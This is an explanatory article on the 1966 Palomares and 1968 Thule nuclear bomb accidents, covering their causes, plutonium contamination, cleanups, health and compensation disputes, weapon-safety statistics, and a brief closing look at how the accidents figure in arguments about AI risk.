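# The Palomares (1966) and Thule (1968) nuclear weapons accidents and the lessons drawn from their aftermath

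## What happened at Palomares and Thule

An American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over the Spanish farming village of Palomares on 17 January 1966. Another B-52, also carrying four, hit the sea ice near Thule Air Base in north-west Greenland on 21 January 1968. None of the eight bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosive in six of them detonated and scattered plutonium over fields in Spain and ice in Greenland.

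Both aircraft were flying airborne alert for the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers. From 1961 to 1968, in an operation code-named Chrome Dome, the command kept armed B-52s in the air around the clock. This meant the United States could strike back even if a surprise Soviet attack destroyed the bombers parked at their bases. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a critical commentary printed alongside the Pentagon's own accident summaries, puts the number aloft at between 6 and 50. The missions were too long for one load of fuel, so tankers refuelled the bombers in flight. On the southern route they did this over Spain every day from 1961, under military agreements the United States and Spain had signed in 1953, according to Sáez Vergara (2019), *Radiological Characterization of site Palomares*, a presentation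 from Spain's energy research centre, CIEMAT.

The bomber at Thule also kept watch over the base's radar station, which would give early warning of Soviet missiles. If contact with Thule was lost, commanders in North America would not know whether the Soviets had bombed the station or a piece of equipment had failed. So an armed B-52 flew figure eights overhead at 35,000 feet, and its crew could look down and report. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland, Part I* (2025) documents that the Air Force kept this watch secret. By 1968 the alert had shrunk to four bombers a day, one of which still went to Thule.

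The US military classes both crashes as "broken arrows". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) defines the term as an accident that involves a nuclear weapon or its components but creates no risk of nuclear war. An event that might start a war has a different code word, "nucflash". A broken arrow doesn't have to involve an explosion, so the term also covers lost or burnt bombs.

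The official US count of nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1980 is 32. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) shows that the Defense Department listed 17 accidents in 1968, 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980. The final list still omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. Officials also removed events from the list, including a 1966 case in which a warhead fell eight feet aboard a Navy ship and was dented, which they downgraded to an "incident". The total depends on the definition used, and 32 is probably low. According to the official account, only Palomares and Thule among the 32 spread nuclear material widely.

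### Palomares, 17 January 1966

Two B-52s met two KC-135 tankers that morning at 31,000 feet. To refuel, the bomber flies up behind and below the tanker, and an operator in the tanker's tail steers a rigid pipe, the boom, into a socket on top of the bomber. One bomber and its tanker collided in the last stage of hooking up, according to Place, Cobb and Defferding's *Palomares Summary Report* (1975), the Defense Nuclear Agency's history of the operation. At 10:22 local time the boom operator of the other tanker, who was busy with his own bomber, reported fireballs and what looked like a section of wing in a flat spin.

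The Air Force did not publish its finding on the cause of the collision. Larry Messinger, one of the bomber's pilots, remembered that they came in a little fast and started to overrun the tanker, and that the boom operator did not call for them to break away. The usual account is that the boom struck the top of the bomber's fuselage and the airframe then failed. All four men in the tanker and three of the seven in the bomber died. The other four parachuted down, one onto land and three into the sea, where fishing boats picked them up. Burning wreckage fell on fields and back yards over several square miles but injured nobody on the ground.

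Searchers numbered the bombs in the order in which they found them:

- Number 1 came down about 900 feet from the beach, south-east of the village, against a soft bank. It was only slightly damaged and leaked nothing.
- Number 2 fell about a mile west of the village. Part of its high explosive detonated and left a crater 20 feet across and 6 feet deep.
- Number 3 fell inside the village limits. Its high explosive also detonated, and pieces flew as far as 500 yards.
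- Number 4 drifted out to sea under its main parachute, and the Navy did not raise it until 7 April.

The two bombs that blew apart hit the ground at high speed because their parachutes failed. Each bomb was a Mark 28, with a maximum yield of 1.45 megatons (the energy of 1.45 million tons of TNT), according to Brookings' *The Palomares “Broken Arrow”, January 1966*. The Center for Defense Information gives 20 to 25 megatons for the bombs, which is far too high.

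Refuelling collisions had happened before. In October 1959 a B-52 carrying two bombs hit its tanker at 32,000 feet over Kentucky. Eight men died, and the Air Force recovered both bombs, one of them partly burnt, without any contamination. Whether collisions like these spread plutonium on the ground depended on how the bombs came down.

### Thule, 21 January 1968

The B-52 keeping watch over Thule had flown from Plattsburgh, New York, with seven men aboard. Before take-off the spare pilot, Alfred D'Amario, put three cloth-covered foam cushions on a heating vent under a seat on the lower deck. Some hours into the flight the cabin was cold, so D'Amario opened a valve to feed hot air from the engines into the heater. The heater was faulty and hardly cooled the air before it reached the vents. Over the next half-hour the cabin became uncomfortably hot, and the cushions caught fire.

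After someone smelled burning rubber, the navigator searched the lower compartment twice before he found a fire behind a metal box. Two extinguishers failed to put it out. At 15:22 US Eastern time, 90 miles south of the base, the captain, John Haug, asked for an emergency landing. Within five minutes the plane had lost electrical power and the smoke was too thick for the pilots to read their instruments. The crew stayed aboard until D'Amario saw the lights of the base directly below, and six men ejected safely. The co-pilot, Leonard Svitenko, who had given up his ejection seat to D'Amario for a rest period, tried to leave through a lower hatch and died of head injuries.

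The bomber flew on with no one aboard, turned through 180 degrees and struck the ice of North Star Bay at 15:39, about 7.5 miles west of the runway. It was carrying about 225,000 pounds of fuel. The high explosive in all four bombs detonated. The fuel burnt a black patch 400 feet by 2,200 feet into the ice, and debris lay over an area of about one mile by three. Investigators never accounted for all the weapon parts.

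Both accidents began as ordinary aviation mishaps, not with the weapons. At Palomares, the bomber probably approached its tanker slightly too fast, and at Thule, cushions on a vent caught fire. Any large flying programme will produce mishaps of this sort sooner or later.

| | Palomares | Thule |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs carried | 4 | 4 |
| Bombs whose high explosive detonated | 2 | 4 |
| Surface | Farmland and village; one bomb in the sea | Sea ice |
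| Population nearby | About 2,000 in the village | None at the crash site; an air base 7.5 miles away |
| Host government's position on nuclear weapons | Spain permitted the refuelling flights, and banned nuclear-armed overflights after the crash | Denmark banned nuclear weapons in public; its prime minister had secretly acquiesced in 1957 |

Greenland was Danish territory, and from 1957 Denmark's declared policy was to keep nuclear weapons out. But that November, the National Security Archive shows, Prime Minister Hans Christian Hansen gave the American ambassador a reply that US officials read as a "green light". The Thule crash exposed this arrangement, which the Danish public had known nothing about.

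### How a hydrogen bomb can blow apart without a nuclear explosion

A hydrogen bomb has two stages. In the primary, high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium. When the bomb works as intended, detonators fire the explosive so that it squeezes the plutonium evenly from all sides until the metal is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The energy of that fission explosion sets off the secondary, which supplies most of the yield.

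To set off a nuclear explosion, the high explosive has to compress the plutonium evenly. A crash or a fire will usually detonate the high explosive at one spot, and the detonation spreads from there, pushing the plutonium sideways and breaking it apart before a chain reaction can build up. Designers turned this into a requirement called one-point safety. Place and colleagues define it as a probability of no more than one in a million that the nuclear yield will exceed the equivalent of four pounds of TNT if the high explosive detonates at any one point. Four pounds is roughly a billionth of what a Mark 28 could release.

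Six bombs detonated at Palomares and Thule under conditions something like this test, and none produced a nuclear yield. *Topical Issues for Assessment of Dose to Palomares Accident Recovery Workers* (Rademacher, 2020), an Air Force Safety Center report, states that there was no nuclear contribution to the Palomares blasts. The six results are good evidence that the design worked, but very weak evidence for the figure of one in a million. Even if the true chance of a nuclear yield had been one in ten, six detonations would have produced none more than half the time. Confidence in the figure has to come from calculation and deliberate testing. The definition also covers only a detonation that starts at a single point, which a crash does not guarantee.

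One-point safety is separate from arming, the sequence that must occur before the bomb will fire as designed. Arming caused a worse scare in January 1961, when an airborne-alert B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its bombs came down by parachute with part of the sequence complete. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that experts still disagree about how close the bomb came to exploding.

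One-point safety limits a bomb's nuclear yield but does not contain its plutonium. Some early bombs did both, because crews carried the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only when needed. When a bomber accidentally dropped one of these weapons near Albuquerque in 1957, the high explosive left a crater 25 feet across, and a survey found no radioactivity beyond its lip. The Palomares and Thule bombs flew with their plutonium inside, surrounded by a shock-sensitive explosive. An interviewee in the Uranium Film Festival's *60 years ago in Palomares* describes that explosive as the weak point in an otherwise good safety system. The US military later replaced it with a more stable one.

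### Plutonium as dust

When high explosive shatters and heats a bomb's plutonium core, much of the metal burns to form oxide, some of it in particles fine enough to stay airborne and be carried by the wind. The bombs also contained uranium, which is far less hazardous than plutonium. In *Characterization of U/Pu particles originating from the nuclear weapon accidents at Palomares*, Lind, Salbu and colleagues (2007) studied particles from both sites that contain both metals.

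Plutonium does its damage at very short range. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in a weapon, gives off alpha particles, which travel three or four centimetres in air and cannot get through a blade of grass or human skin. A person can stand on contaminated ground and receive almost no radiation from it. Swallowing the dust is also less dangerous than it sounds because the gut absorbs very little plutonium, as Beyea and von Hippel (2019) note in *History of Dose, Risk, and Compensation Assessments for US Veterans*.

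When plutonium is inhaled, however, insoluble oxide particles lodge in the lung and irradiate nearby cells for years, while some of the plutonium moves slowly through the blood to the liver and bones. Rademacher names lung, liver and bone cancer as the main risks, based on animal experiments and studies of Soviet plutonium workers. Those workers had some of the highest internal exposures on record, so the evidence is firmer for large intakes than for small ones.

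The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the dust is in the air. The amount that wind lifts from the ground drops quickly in the weeks after an accident, as particles settle into the soil. Ploughing, scraping or driving over the ground can stir the dust up again.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, meaning that half of any quantity decays in that time. Sixty years after the Palomares crash, about 99.8 per cent of the plutonium had not decayed, and after a thousand years the figure will be about 97 per cent. A cleanup therefore cannot rely on waiting for it to decay. Crews can remove the soil or plough the plutonium deeper. Where they do neither, someone has to control the use of the land for longer than any government has lasted.

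### How much plutonium escaped at Palomares

Estimates usually run from about 3 to 9 kilograms. The best documented is Sáez Vergara's estimate of about 6 kilograms over 226 hectares, derived from the contamination map that the US Air Force drew up in February 1966. *The Sound of Silence*, a 2022 study of how pregnant and breastfeeding women in Spain talk about environmental risks, mentions nine kilograms in passing. The Uranium Film Festival interview gives about 10 kilograms over 635 hectares.

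The map shows why nobody can settle the matter. About 200 servicemen surveyed the ground for six weeks with at most 20 alpha detectors, which were fragile and often broke down. Alpha particles have a very short range, so the surveyors had to hold the detectors almost against the soil, and a film of moisture could hide the plutonium beneath it. Analysts then converted the counts into plutonium per square metre and multiplied by area. On Sáez Vergara's figures, some 12 of the 13 terabecquerels of radioactivity on the map (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second) lay in just 2.2 hectares, about one per cent of the contaminated land. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the average level in a few small, heavily contaminated patches, where a modest error in the readings changes it by kilograms.

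Analysts could instead subtract the plutonium that recovery teams collected from the amount in the bombs. DIIS (2009), a report by the Danish Institute for International Studies, includes such a plutonium balance sheet for Thule. The method requires knowing how much plutonium each bomb contained, but the United States keeps the details of its weapon designs secret.

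## Cleaning up, and answering to people afterwards

A cleanup cannot remove every particle of plutonium, so its planners have to agree on a level at which to stop. At Palomares the American and Spanish governments set those levels in early 1966, in the units of their surveyors' alpha detectors. *Remediation after the Palomares Accident*, a CIEMAT presentation (Sancho Llerandi, 2013), lists the levels for soil and equates 130 counts per minute with 1 microgram of plutonium per square metre. At that rate, 700 counts per minute is about 5.4 micrograms per square metre, and the other values in the table are converted in the same way.

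| Detector reading (counts per minute) | Plutonium per square metre | What crews had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60,000 | Above about 460 micrograms | Remove the soil to the United States |
| 700 to 60,000 | About 5.4 to 460 micrograms | Water and plough |
| Below 700 | Below about 5.4 micrograms | Water only |

Where crews could not plough, as on some of the hillsides, they could leave readings of up to 10,000 counts per minute, or about 77 micrograms. *Nuclear Waste* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the middle band differently. In its account, crews were to wash or dig over soil between 10,000 and 60,000 counts, and only to water soil below 10,000. Both accounts put the threshold for shipping soil out of Spain at 60,000 counts.

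Crews stripped 832 cubic metres of soil from 2.2 hectares, to an average depth of just under 4 centimetres, and watered and ploughed 115 hectares. If the governments had demanded removal at 700 counts, scraping the ploughed land to the same depth would have produced more than 40,000 cubic metres of soil, enough to fill over 200,000 barrels, compared with the roughly 4,800 that the United States shipped.

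Published tonnages for this shipment differ mainly because some cover only the soil and others include vegetation. The 832 cubic metres are soil alone, and crews also packed 306 cubic metres of shredded vegetation. GAO gives 1,400 tons for both together, or about 1,270 tonnes if those are American tons of 907 kilograms. Soil weighs very roughly 1.3 to 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, depending on how damp and compacted it is, so estimates based on volume can range from 1,100 to 1,300 tonnes for the soil alone. The soil's weight is also a poor guide to how much plutonium it contained.

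Ploughing dilutes plutonium in the soil but does not remove it. The fresh dust lay in the top centimetre, where 60,000 counts meant about 88 becquerels (decays per second) per gram. Mixing it evenly through the top 15 centimetres would reduce that to about 6 becquerels per gram, close to the 5 at which Spain now begins to restrict land use. The 1966 levels were therefore less lax than they look beside modern ones, if the surveyors had found the plutonium and the ploughs mixed it well. Neither was certain, because the surveyors had few working detectors.

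### The ice at Thule

Crews at Thule could not plough the contamination under, and they had to work before the sea ice broke up in summer, when wreckage and plutonium would sink into the bay or drift away on floes. The Danish government insisted that the Americans take the material out of Greenland before then. Leaving it there would have been awkward given Denmark's declared ban on nuclear weapons, and Danes voted in a general election two days after the crash. Inuit families in the district also hunted seals and walruses in these waters.

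Crews started in the polar night, in temperatures around minus 40 degrees. Graders scraped the blackened crust into rows, loaders lifted it into boxes, and trucks carried the boxes across the ice to the base, where workers packed the contents into large steel tanks. Ships took the tanks to the United States, the last of them in September. The Pentagon's summary, reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, gives the total as 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris. That is about 6,700 cubic metres, eight times the volume of soil taken from Palomares.

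The usual estimate is that this work removed about 90 per cent of the plutonium on the surface of the ice, nearly all of which was in the black crust. This is not a percentage of all the plutonium in the four bombs, because it leaves out the plutonium that the impact drove through the ice, any that the smoke carried off, and debris that sank.

Danish scientists have sampled the seabed repeatedly since 1968. Their early estimates put about half a kilogram of plutonium in the sediment, and later ones are higher. As at Palomares, the total is hard to estimate because a large share of the plutonium is in scattered particles, so the result depends on whether a sample happens to contain one. Most of the plutonium has stayed in the mud. Levels are raised in animals that live on the bottom, but there is little sign of it in seals or seabirds. On land, Denmark's health authority concluded in 2011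 that the dose to people around Thule was below the recommended limit even under extreme assumptions.

### The land at Palomares since 1966

Spanish scientists kept testing the air, crops and soil at Palomares after the Americans left. The authorities thought this was enough because there was little farming or building on the affected land. But in the 1980s farmers levelled ground and built two reservoirs around the place where bomb number 2 had fallen, and from the 1990s tourism brought pressure to build houses. When CIEMAT reassessed the area in the late 1990s, it found more plutonium than previously estimated.

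The standard was tightening at the same time. In 1996 the European Union told its members to limit the public's exposure to 1 millisievert a year, compared with the 50 that American nuclear workers may receive. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for the harm different kinds of radiation do.) Spain then set two levels for Palomares. Where using the land could give someone 1 millisievert a year, the authorities could restrict some uses, and at 5 they would ban all use. These doses correspond to 5 and 25 becquerels of plutonium per gram of soil.

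CIEMAT surveyed 660 hectares between 2006 and 2008, using a method that avoided the main weakness of the 1966 survey. Weapons plutonium slowly produces americium-241, which gives off gamma rays. These can pass through some soil, so surveyors could measure the americium from above and multiply by four to estimate the plutonium. They also drilled 321 boreholes, some 5 metres deep, and used ground-penetrating radar to locate two buried pits. The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the survey and judged it sound.

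The survey found about 50,000 cubic metres of soil above the limits, holding roughly 485 grams of plutonium. That is about 8 per cent of the 6 kilograms that Sáez Vergara estimates fell on the land. Some of the other 92 per cent went to America, some blew away, and some is spread too thinly to count. Even so, the first cleanup probably dealt with most of the plutonium by weight, but what remained was enough to close land forty years later. CIEMAT took control of the worst areas and put up fences and signs. Reports usually give the affected area as 40 or 41 hectares, the size of the zones CIEMAT studied closely, but Sancho Llerandi puts the area of topsoil above the limits at about 20 hectares.

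CIEMAT also drew up a plan to finish the cleanup. Much of the plutonium clings to the finest grains, so sieving the soil, first dry and then wet, could reduce the contaminated volume from 50,000 cubic metres to about 6,000. The work would take three years and cost 31 million euros at 2009 prices, not counting final disposal. But Spain has nowhere to dispose of even the smaller amount.

The plan therefore depends on the United States. In 2015 the two governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on a further cleanup. Spain wants a binding agreement under which the United States takes the soil, and the European Commission found in 2019 that cleanup work was on hold while Spain waited for an agreement. The United States has negotiated, and a White House statement of May 2023 mentioned the talks, but State Department officials told GAO that the two sides had reached no final agreement.

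In January 2026, Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, considered a proposed housing development near the beach, about a kilometre from the village. Salvemos Mojácar, a local environmental group, had objected that cleanup crews washed vehicles there in 1966 and that building work could release contaminated dust. The CSN's *Propuesta de dictamen técnico en relación con la alegación número 7* (2026), a draft opinion, rejects the objection on the grounds that radiation outside the restricted zones is similar to the natural background. The CSN also expects CIEMAT to build another fence.

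Campaigners have taken the issue to the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid. In July 2021 the court rejected an argument by Ecologistas en Acción, a national environmental group, that the CSN had a legal duty to deal with the soil, according to Euro Weekly News' *Another twist in the Palomares story* (2021). The group then began proceedings over the environment ministry's duties. In September 2026 Salvemos Mojácar announced a further challenge to demand that the government decontaminate 41 hectares in Palomares and neighbouring Vera, according to Actualidad Almanzora's *Tercer recurso de los ecologistas ante la Audiencia Nacional* (2026).

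For some weeks, judges at Spain's Audiencia Nacional were unsure whether the case over the government's inaction at Palomares was theirs to decide. Actualidad Almanzora's *La Audiencia Nacional juzgará la inactividad del Gobierno en Palomares* (2026), published on 3 November, reports that they concluded it was. Later that month, a ruling on whether to order a cleanup was still about a year away, according to the same outlet's *La Audiencia Nacional no decidirá si ordena al Gobierno descontaminar Palomares* (2026).

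### What the health evidence can show

Soil surveys measure plutonium in the ground, not how much of it people have taken in, and a measured dose doesn't show that anyone has fallen ill.

Since 1966 Spanish scientists have given about 150 people who lived in Palomares at the time a yearly physical examination and measured the plutonium in their bodies, according to *Spain Program*, a page from the US Department of Energy, which helped pay for the work. The participants are volunteers. They give urine over 24 hours away from Palomares, so that local dust cannot get into the sample. The official programme has reported no illness caused by plutonium, and European inspectors concluded in 2010 that the radiological impact on the public appeared to be very small.

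This is fairly good evidence that the people tested did not take in large amounts, but much weaker evidence about illness. Several dozen of any 150 people will get cancer in their lifetimes, so one or two extra cases would be impossible to pick out. Sancho Llerandi also lists easing anxiety, through "the psychological effect of medical examination", among the aims of the examinations.

Critics such as the American chemist Michael Ketterer and the Spanish journalist José Herrera Plaza call the cleanup or the studies inadequate. In an interview with Blanco (2026), *José Herrera Plaza, periodista*, Herrera Plaza describes Palomares as a kind of free port where Europe's nuclear rules do not apply. The criticism of the cleanup has solid support, because CIEMAT's own survey found land contaminated above the legal limits. The complaint about secrecy also has solid support. The agreement between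 the two countries required both agencies to consent before anyone could release unpublished reports from the programme, and CIEMAT alone now decides.

A more serious accusation reached an international court in 2024. A conservation group complained that the authorities had experimented on villagers without their consent until 2009, and had let them swallow and inhale radioactive particles in order to study the effects, as The Diplomat (2024) reported. The US Atomic Energy Commission and its Spanish counterpart did agree, on 25 February 1966, to study how plutonium behaved in people and in the environment, in a rural area "that has been decontaminated". The barrels of soil did not leave Spain until late March, so the villagers became research subjects before the cleanup was over. But the agreement does not show that anyone left plutonium in place for the sake of the research, and the cost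 of removing more soil is enough to explain why it was left.

The health evidence at Thule comes from Danish workers, who began to report illnesses in the 1980s. The government ordered an investigation in 1986. One Danish institute found that cancer was 40 per cent more common among men who had worked on the cleanup than among men who had worked at the base before or after it. A second institute found a rate 50 per cent above that of the general population, but could not conclude that radiation was the cause. The first comparison is more useful because both groups had taken jobs at the same remote base. But without individual dose measurements, researchers could not check whether the men who took in more plutonium had more cancer, as one would expect if plutonium was responsible. Later register studies found no clear excess in deaths or hospital admissions.

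About 1,600 American servicemen worked at Palomares. Scientists do have measurements for these men but disagree about how to interpret them. The men gave urine samples in the field, where dust from their hands and clothing could fall into the bottle, so a high reading might mean a dangerous intake or a contaminated sample. The Air Force set aside many of the early results for this reason, and its estimates of the men's doses have been disputed ever since. Beyea and von Hippel trace the dispute in their history of the veterans' claims.

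### Payments and claims

Governments have mostly paid people without requiring proof that plutonium made them ill, so the payments do not settle whether it did. After the Palomares crash, the United States paid villagers roughly $700,000 to settle around 500 claims, largely for lost crops and damaged property. Nearly 200 Danish workers tried to sue the United States in 1987 and failed, but their case led to the release of many classified documents. In 1995 the Danish government paid about 1,700 people 50,000 kroner each, without accepting that radiation had harmed them.

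American veterans had to wait longer. For decades, most of them had to convince the Department of Veterans Affairs that their service had caused their illness, which was very hard because the dose estimates were disputed. In 2022 Congress added both cleanups to the list of duties for which the department presumes that certain cancers are connected to service, which opened the way to disability payments and medical care.

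Another bill, H.R. 10115, would make veterans of both cleanups eligible for a lump sum. It would amend the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which compensates people who developed certain illnesses after exposure linked to the nuclear weapons programme. James Moylan, Guam's delegate to Congress, introduced the bill in August 2026. It would also raise the maximum payment from $100,000 to $150,000, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

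The U.S. House of Representatives' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) covers people who worked on site at Palomares up to 31 March 1967 or at Thule up to 25 September 1968. They could also recover medical costs that no insurer had paid. To help prove they were there, they could submit someone else's sworn statement alongside other evidence.

However, the text adds the two cleanups to the part of the 1990 act on leukaemia but not to the next part, on other cancers. Veterans with lung, liver or bone cancer, the main risks from plutonium, might therefore not qualify unless Congress changes the wording.

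The House referred the bill to its Judiciary and Energy and Commerce committees on 17 August, the last action listed on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). On 3 December the United States was still considering the payment to 350 Palomares veterans, according to Actualidad Almanzora's *EE. UU. valora indemnizar con 150.000 dólares a 350 veteranos* (2026).

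## How the accidents are used in arguments about containment and AI

Airborne alert continued for two years after the Palomares crash. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, proposed cutting the flights. The early-warning radar stations were fully working by then, American missiles could do much of the bombers' job, and the cut would save the Pentagon $123 million a year. The Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, opposed the plan, and the two sides settled on four armed bombers a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) instead places the reduction to four aircraft before the Palomares crash. In both versions, strategy and money seem to have been bigger reasons for the cut than the plutonium in Spain.

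One of the four bombers kept circling over Thule. The officials who agreed to the compromise may not have known about this flight, because the command had decided that civilian authorities had no "need to know" such details. Airborne alert ended on 22 January 1968, the day after the Thule crash. Armed bombers then stood alert on the ground, where a fire could still reach their weapons, but they no longer refuelled in mid-air over other countries.

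Other changes took longer. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any nuclear weapons accident that might raise the risk of war. By 1979 the Los Alamos laboratory had developed an explosive that is much harder to set off by impact or fire. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist, thought the bombs at Palomares and Thule would probably not have detonated if they had contained this explosive.

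### Putting a number on the risk

Carl Walske, the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, travelled to Denmark to deal with the aftermath of the Thule crash. He came to believe that the weapons laboratories' safety standards depended on a questionable use of statistics. The laboratories usually promised that the chance of an accidental detonation during storage, transport and handling was one in a million. They rarely specified whether that chance applied to one weapon or a whole weapon system, or to a year or a lifetime. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, so the overall risk depended heavily on which they meant.

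| What "one in a million" covers | Chance of an accidental detonation somewhere in the arsenal, per year | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole arsenal, for a year | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| One weapon, for a 20-year life | 0.15% | 3% |
| One weapon, for a year | 3% | 45% |

The 3 per cent a year in the bottom row is one in a million multiplied by 30,000. The table assumes that every weapon only just meets the limit and that one weapon's detonation doesn't affect the chance of another's.

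In March 1968 Walske issued limits that did specify the unit. A single weapon in normal storage and operation was to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating over its lifetime. In an "abnormal environment", such as a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine, the limit was one in a million.

A 1987 history by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, gives a different version of the standard. As summarised in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), that version allowed a one-in-a-million chance per year for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, in both normal and abnormal environments. The two versions are close. If 10,000 weapons each last ten years, one in a billion per weapon lifetime comes to one in a million a year for the whole arsenal. For accidents, the versions agree if about one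 weapon a year is in a crash or a fire. The official list has roughly one accident a year, though some involved several bombs.

Setting these limits did not ensure that weapons would meet them. Walske's memo contained no guidance for designers on how to comply, and he expected the new standards to add nothing to development time or cost.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1957 Sandia report proposed that the expected number of deaths from accidental detonations each year should not exceed the number of Americans killed by natural disasters. An analysis on the federation's site applies the same rule to nuclear terrorism and calculates a maximum acceptable risk of 0.5 per cent a year. If an accidental detonation would kill a similar number of people, a risk of 3 per cent a year would be six times the maximum under Sandia's rule.

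### Why pessimists expect accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined airborne alert and both crashes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His most disturbing example is the bomber flights that kept watch over Thule. They were meant to prevent false alarms, but the 1968 crash could have caused one if the bomber had hit the radar station instead of the bay. Commanders in North America would have lost the station and the bomber at the same moment, with no sign of a nuclear explosion, just as they would have in a surprise attack with conventional weapons. Their only other source of information was an unreliable undersea cable. The scenario is not far-fetched, because the bomber came down 7.5 miles from the base with nobody at the controls.

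The watch had also helped to clear up a false alarm on the night of 24 November 1961. Headquarters lost all its links to the warning stations, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Controllers then reached a B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew contacted the station. The same flights therefore reduced one risk of accidental war and created another, and nobody has shown which was larger.

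The journalist Eric Schlosser makes a broader case in *Command and Control* (2013), which centres on the explosion of a missile in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980. During routine maintenance, part of a technician's wrench fell off, bounced around the silo and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force had ordered crews to use a different wrench, but it wasn't to hand and the team was running late. The Nation's review of the book, *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, draws the general lesson that the parts of such a system, including the people, interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and that people working under cumbersome rules will take shortcuts.

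The review also explains what weapons designers call the "always/never" problem. A nuclear weapon must always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise, but almost anything that helps prevent unintended firing makes the weapon slightly less certain to fire on command. The military more often favoured "always", but engineers once fitted a submarine missile warhead with a safety device and later discovered that the warhead could not fire at all.

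Sandia ran into this trade-off when it designed a "supersafe" bomb, meant not to scatter plutonium even if it fell from 40,000 feet. Its padding and thick casing would have made it three or four times as heavy as most hydrogen bombs. A B-52 could not have carried as many of them, so the bomb was never built. Schlosser recounts that the Air Force had become more receptive to the project partly because such a bomb might let it resume airborne alert, a dangerous practice that would have offset some of the gain in safety.

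After Thule, Sandia engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they failed. Designers had assumed that current could not pass between physically separate circuits. The engineers found that charred circuit board can conduct electricity and that melted solder can reconnect wires. A fire could therefore let current bypass a safety device that still worked.

Pessimists also argue that institutions learn late, often after someone has warned them. In 1958 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that a crash could set off a weapon's high explosive, scatter plutonium and require an evacuation and a cleanup. His description broadly fits the Palomares accident eight years later. But the Joint Chiefs were concerned with the risk of a nuclear detonation, which they called negligible.

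The same thing happened with the bombs' electrical safety. In the mid-1970s, according to the National Security Archive, Sandia identified four weapons that needed urgent attention because they might detonate in an accident. One was the Mark 28, the type that crashed at both Palomares and Thule. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had yet detonated by accident, they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons were still a concern in the 1987 history.

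Engineers often lacked the information they needed. In Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Schlosser describes a 225-page Pentagon document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between 1957 and 1967. Sandia's two leading safety engineers first saw it when Schlosser showed it to them. He also describes a fire at Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961 that is missing from the official list of 32 accidents. A fighter's fuel tanks dropped onto the runway and ignited, and flames engulfed the Mark 28 nuclear bomb beneath the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosive could detonate.

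### How much a clean record proves

Even so, no American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear yield by accident. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* attributes this to safety systems, at least some of which worked. Schlosser credits the engineers' skill and military discipline, as well as luck.

The safety systems deserve more credit for guarding against some dangers than others. One-point safety was deliberately tested, but the protection against accidental arming was weaker. At Goldsboro in 1961, a single switch kept one of the hydrogen bombs from exploding, and Schlosser notes that engineers later found other switches of the same type to be defective.

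William Stevens, who became head of Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968, found reports of 23 weapons that had been directly exposed to fire without detonating. If each exposure independently carried the same chance of a detonation, *p*, the chance that none of the 23 would detonate was (1 − *p*)²³. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the record is compatible with a risk as high as about 12 per cent each time a weapon was exposed to fire.

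That figure is an upper limit, and the true risk could have been tiny and still produced the same record. But to support a claim of one in a million by counting alone, Stevens would have needed about three million fires without a detonation. The 23 weapons also differed in design and burned in different fires, which makes the record harder to apply to any particular bomb.

Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later held a senior Pentagon post, thought that "the past safety record means nothing for the future". This goes too far, because 23 clean results do rule out a risk as high as, say, one in two. But Iklé was right that new designs and new situations kept appearing, which made the old results an increasingly poor guide to the safety of the weapons then in service.

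Schlosser goes too far in the other direction when he argues, in the interview with Drollette, that an accidental detonation will happen eventually if the odds are above zero. That follows if the risk never drops below some fixed level above zero. But if a risk of 1 per cent a year halves every decade, the chance that the accident ever happens is only about 18 per cent. Schlosser also says that today's weapons are far safer than ever, so a steady risk is a poor assumption.

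### How well the analogy fits AI

Writers on AI usually cite nuclear accidents as a group and seldom discuss Palomares or Thule in detail. Schlosser's book had an early influence. On LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of AI, a discussion of whether the world's elites would handle AI well included long excerpts from the book, among them the passages on Walske's standards and the 23 fires.

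The excerpts are good evidence that senior officials can leave a known hazard in place for years because nothing has gone wrong yet. They are weaker evidence about elites in general, because Schlosser chose episodes for a book about danger. Officials also stopped airborne alert within a day of the Thule crash, once the political damage was great enough.

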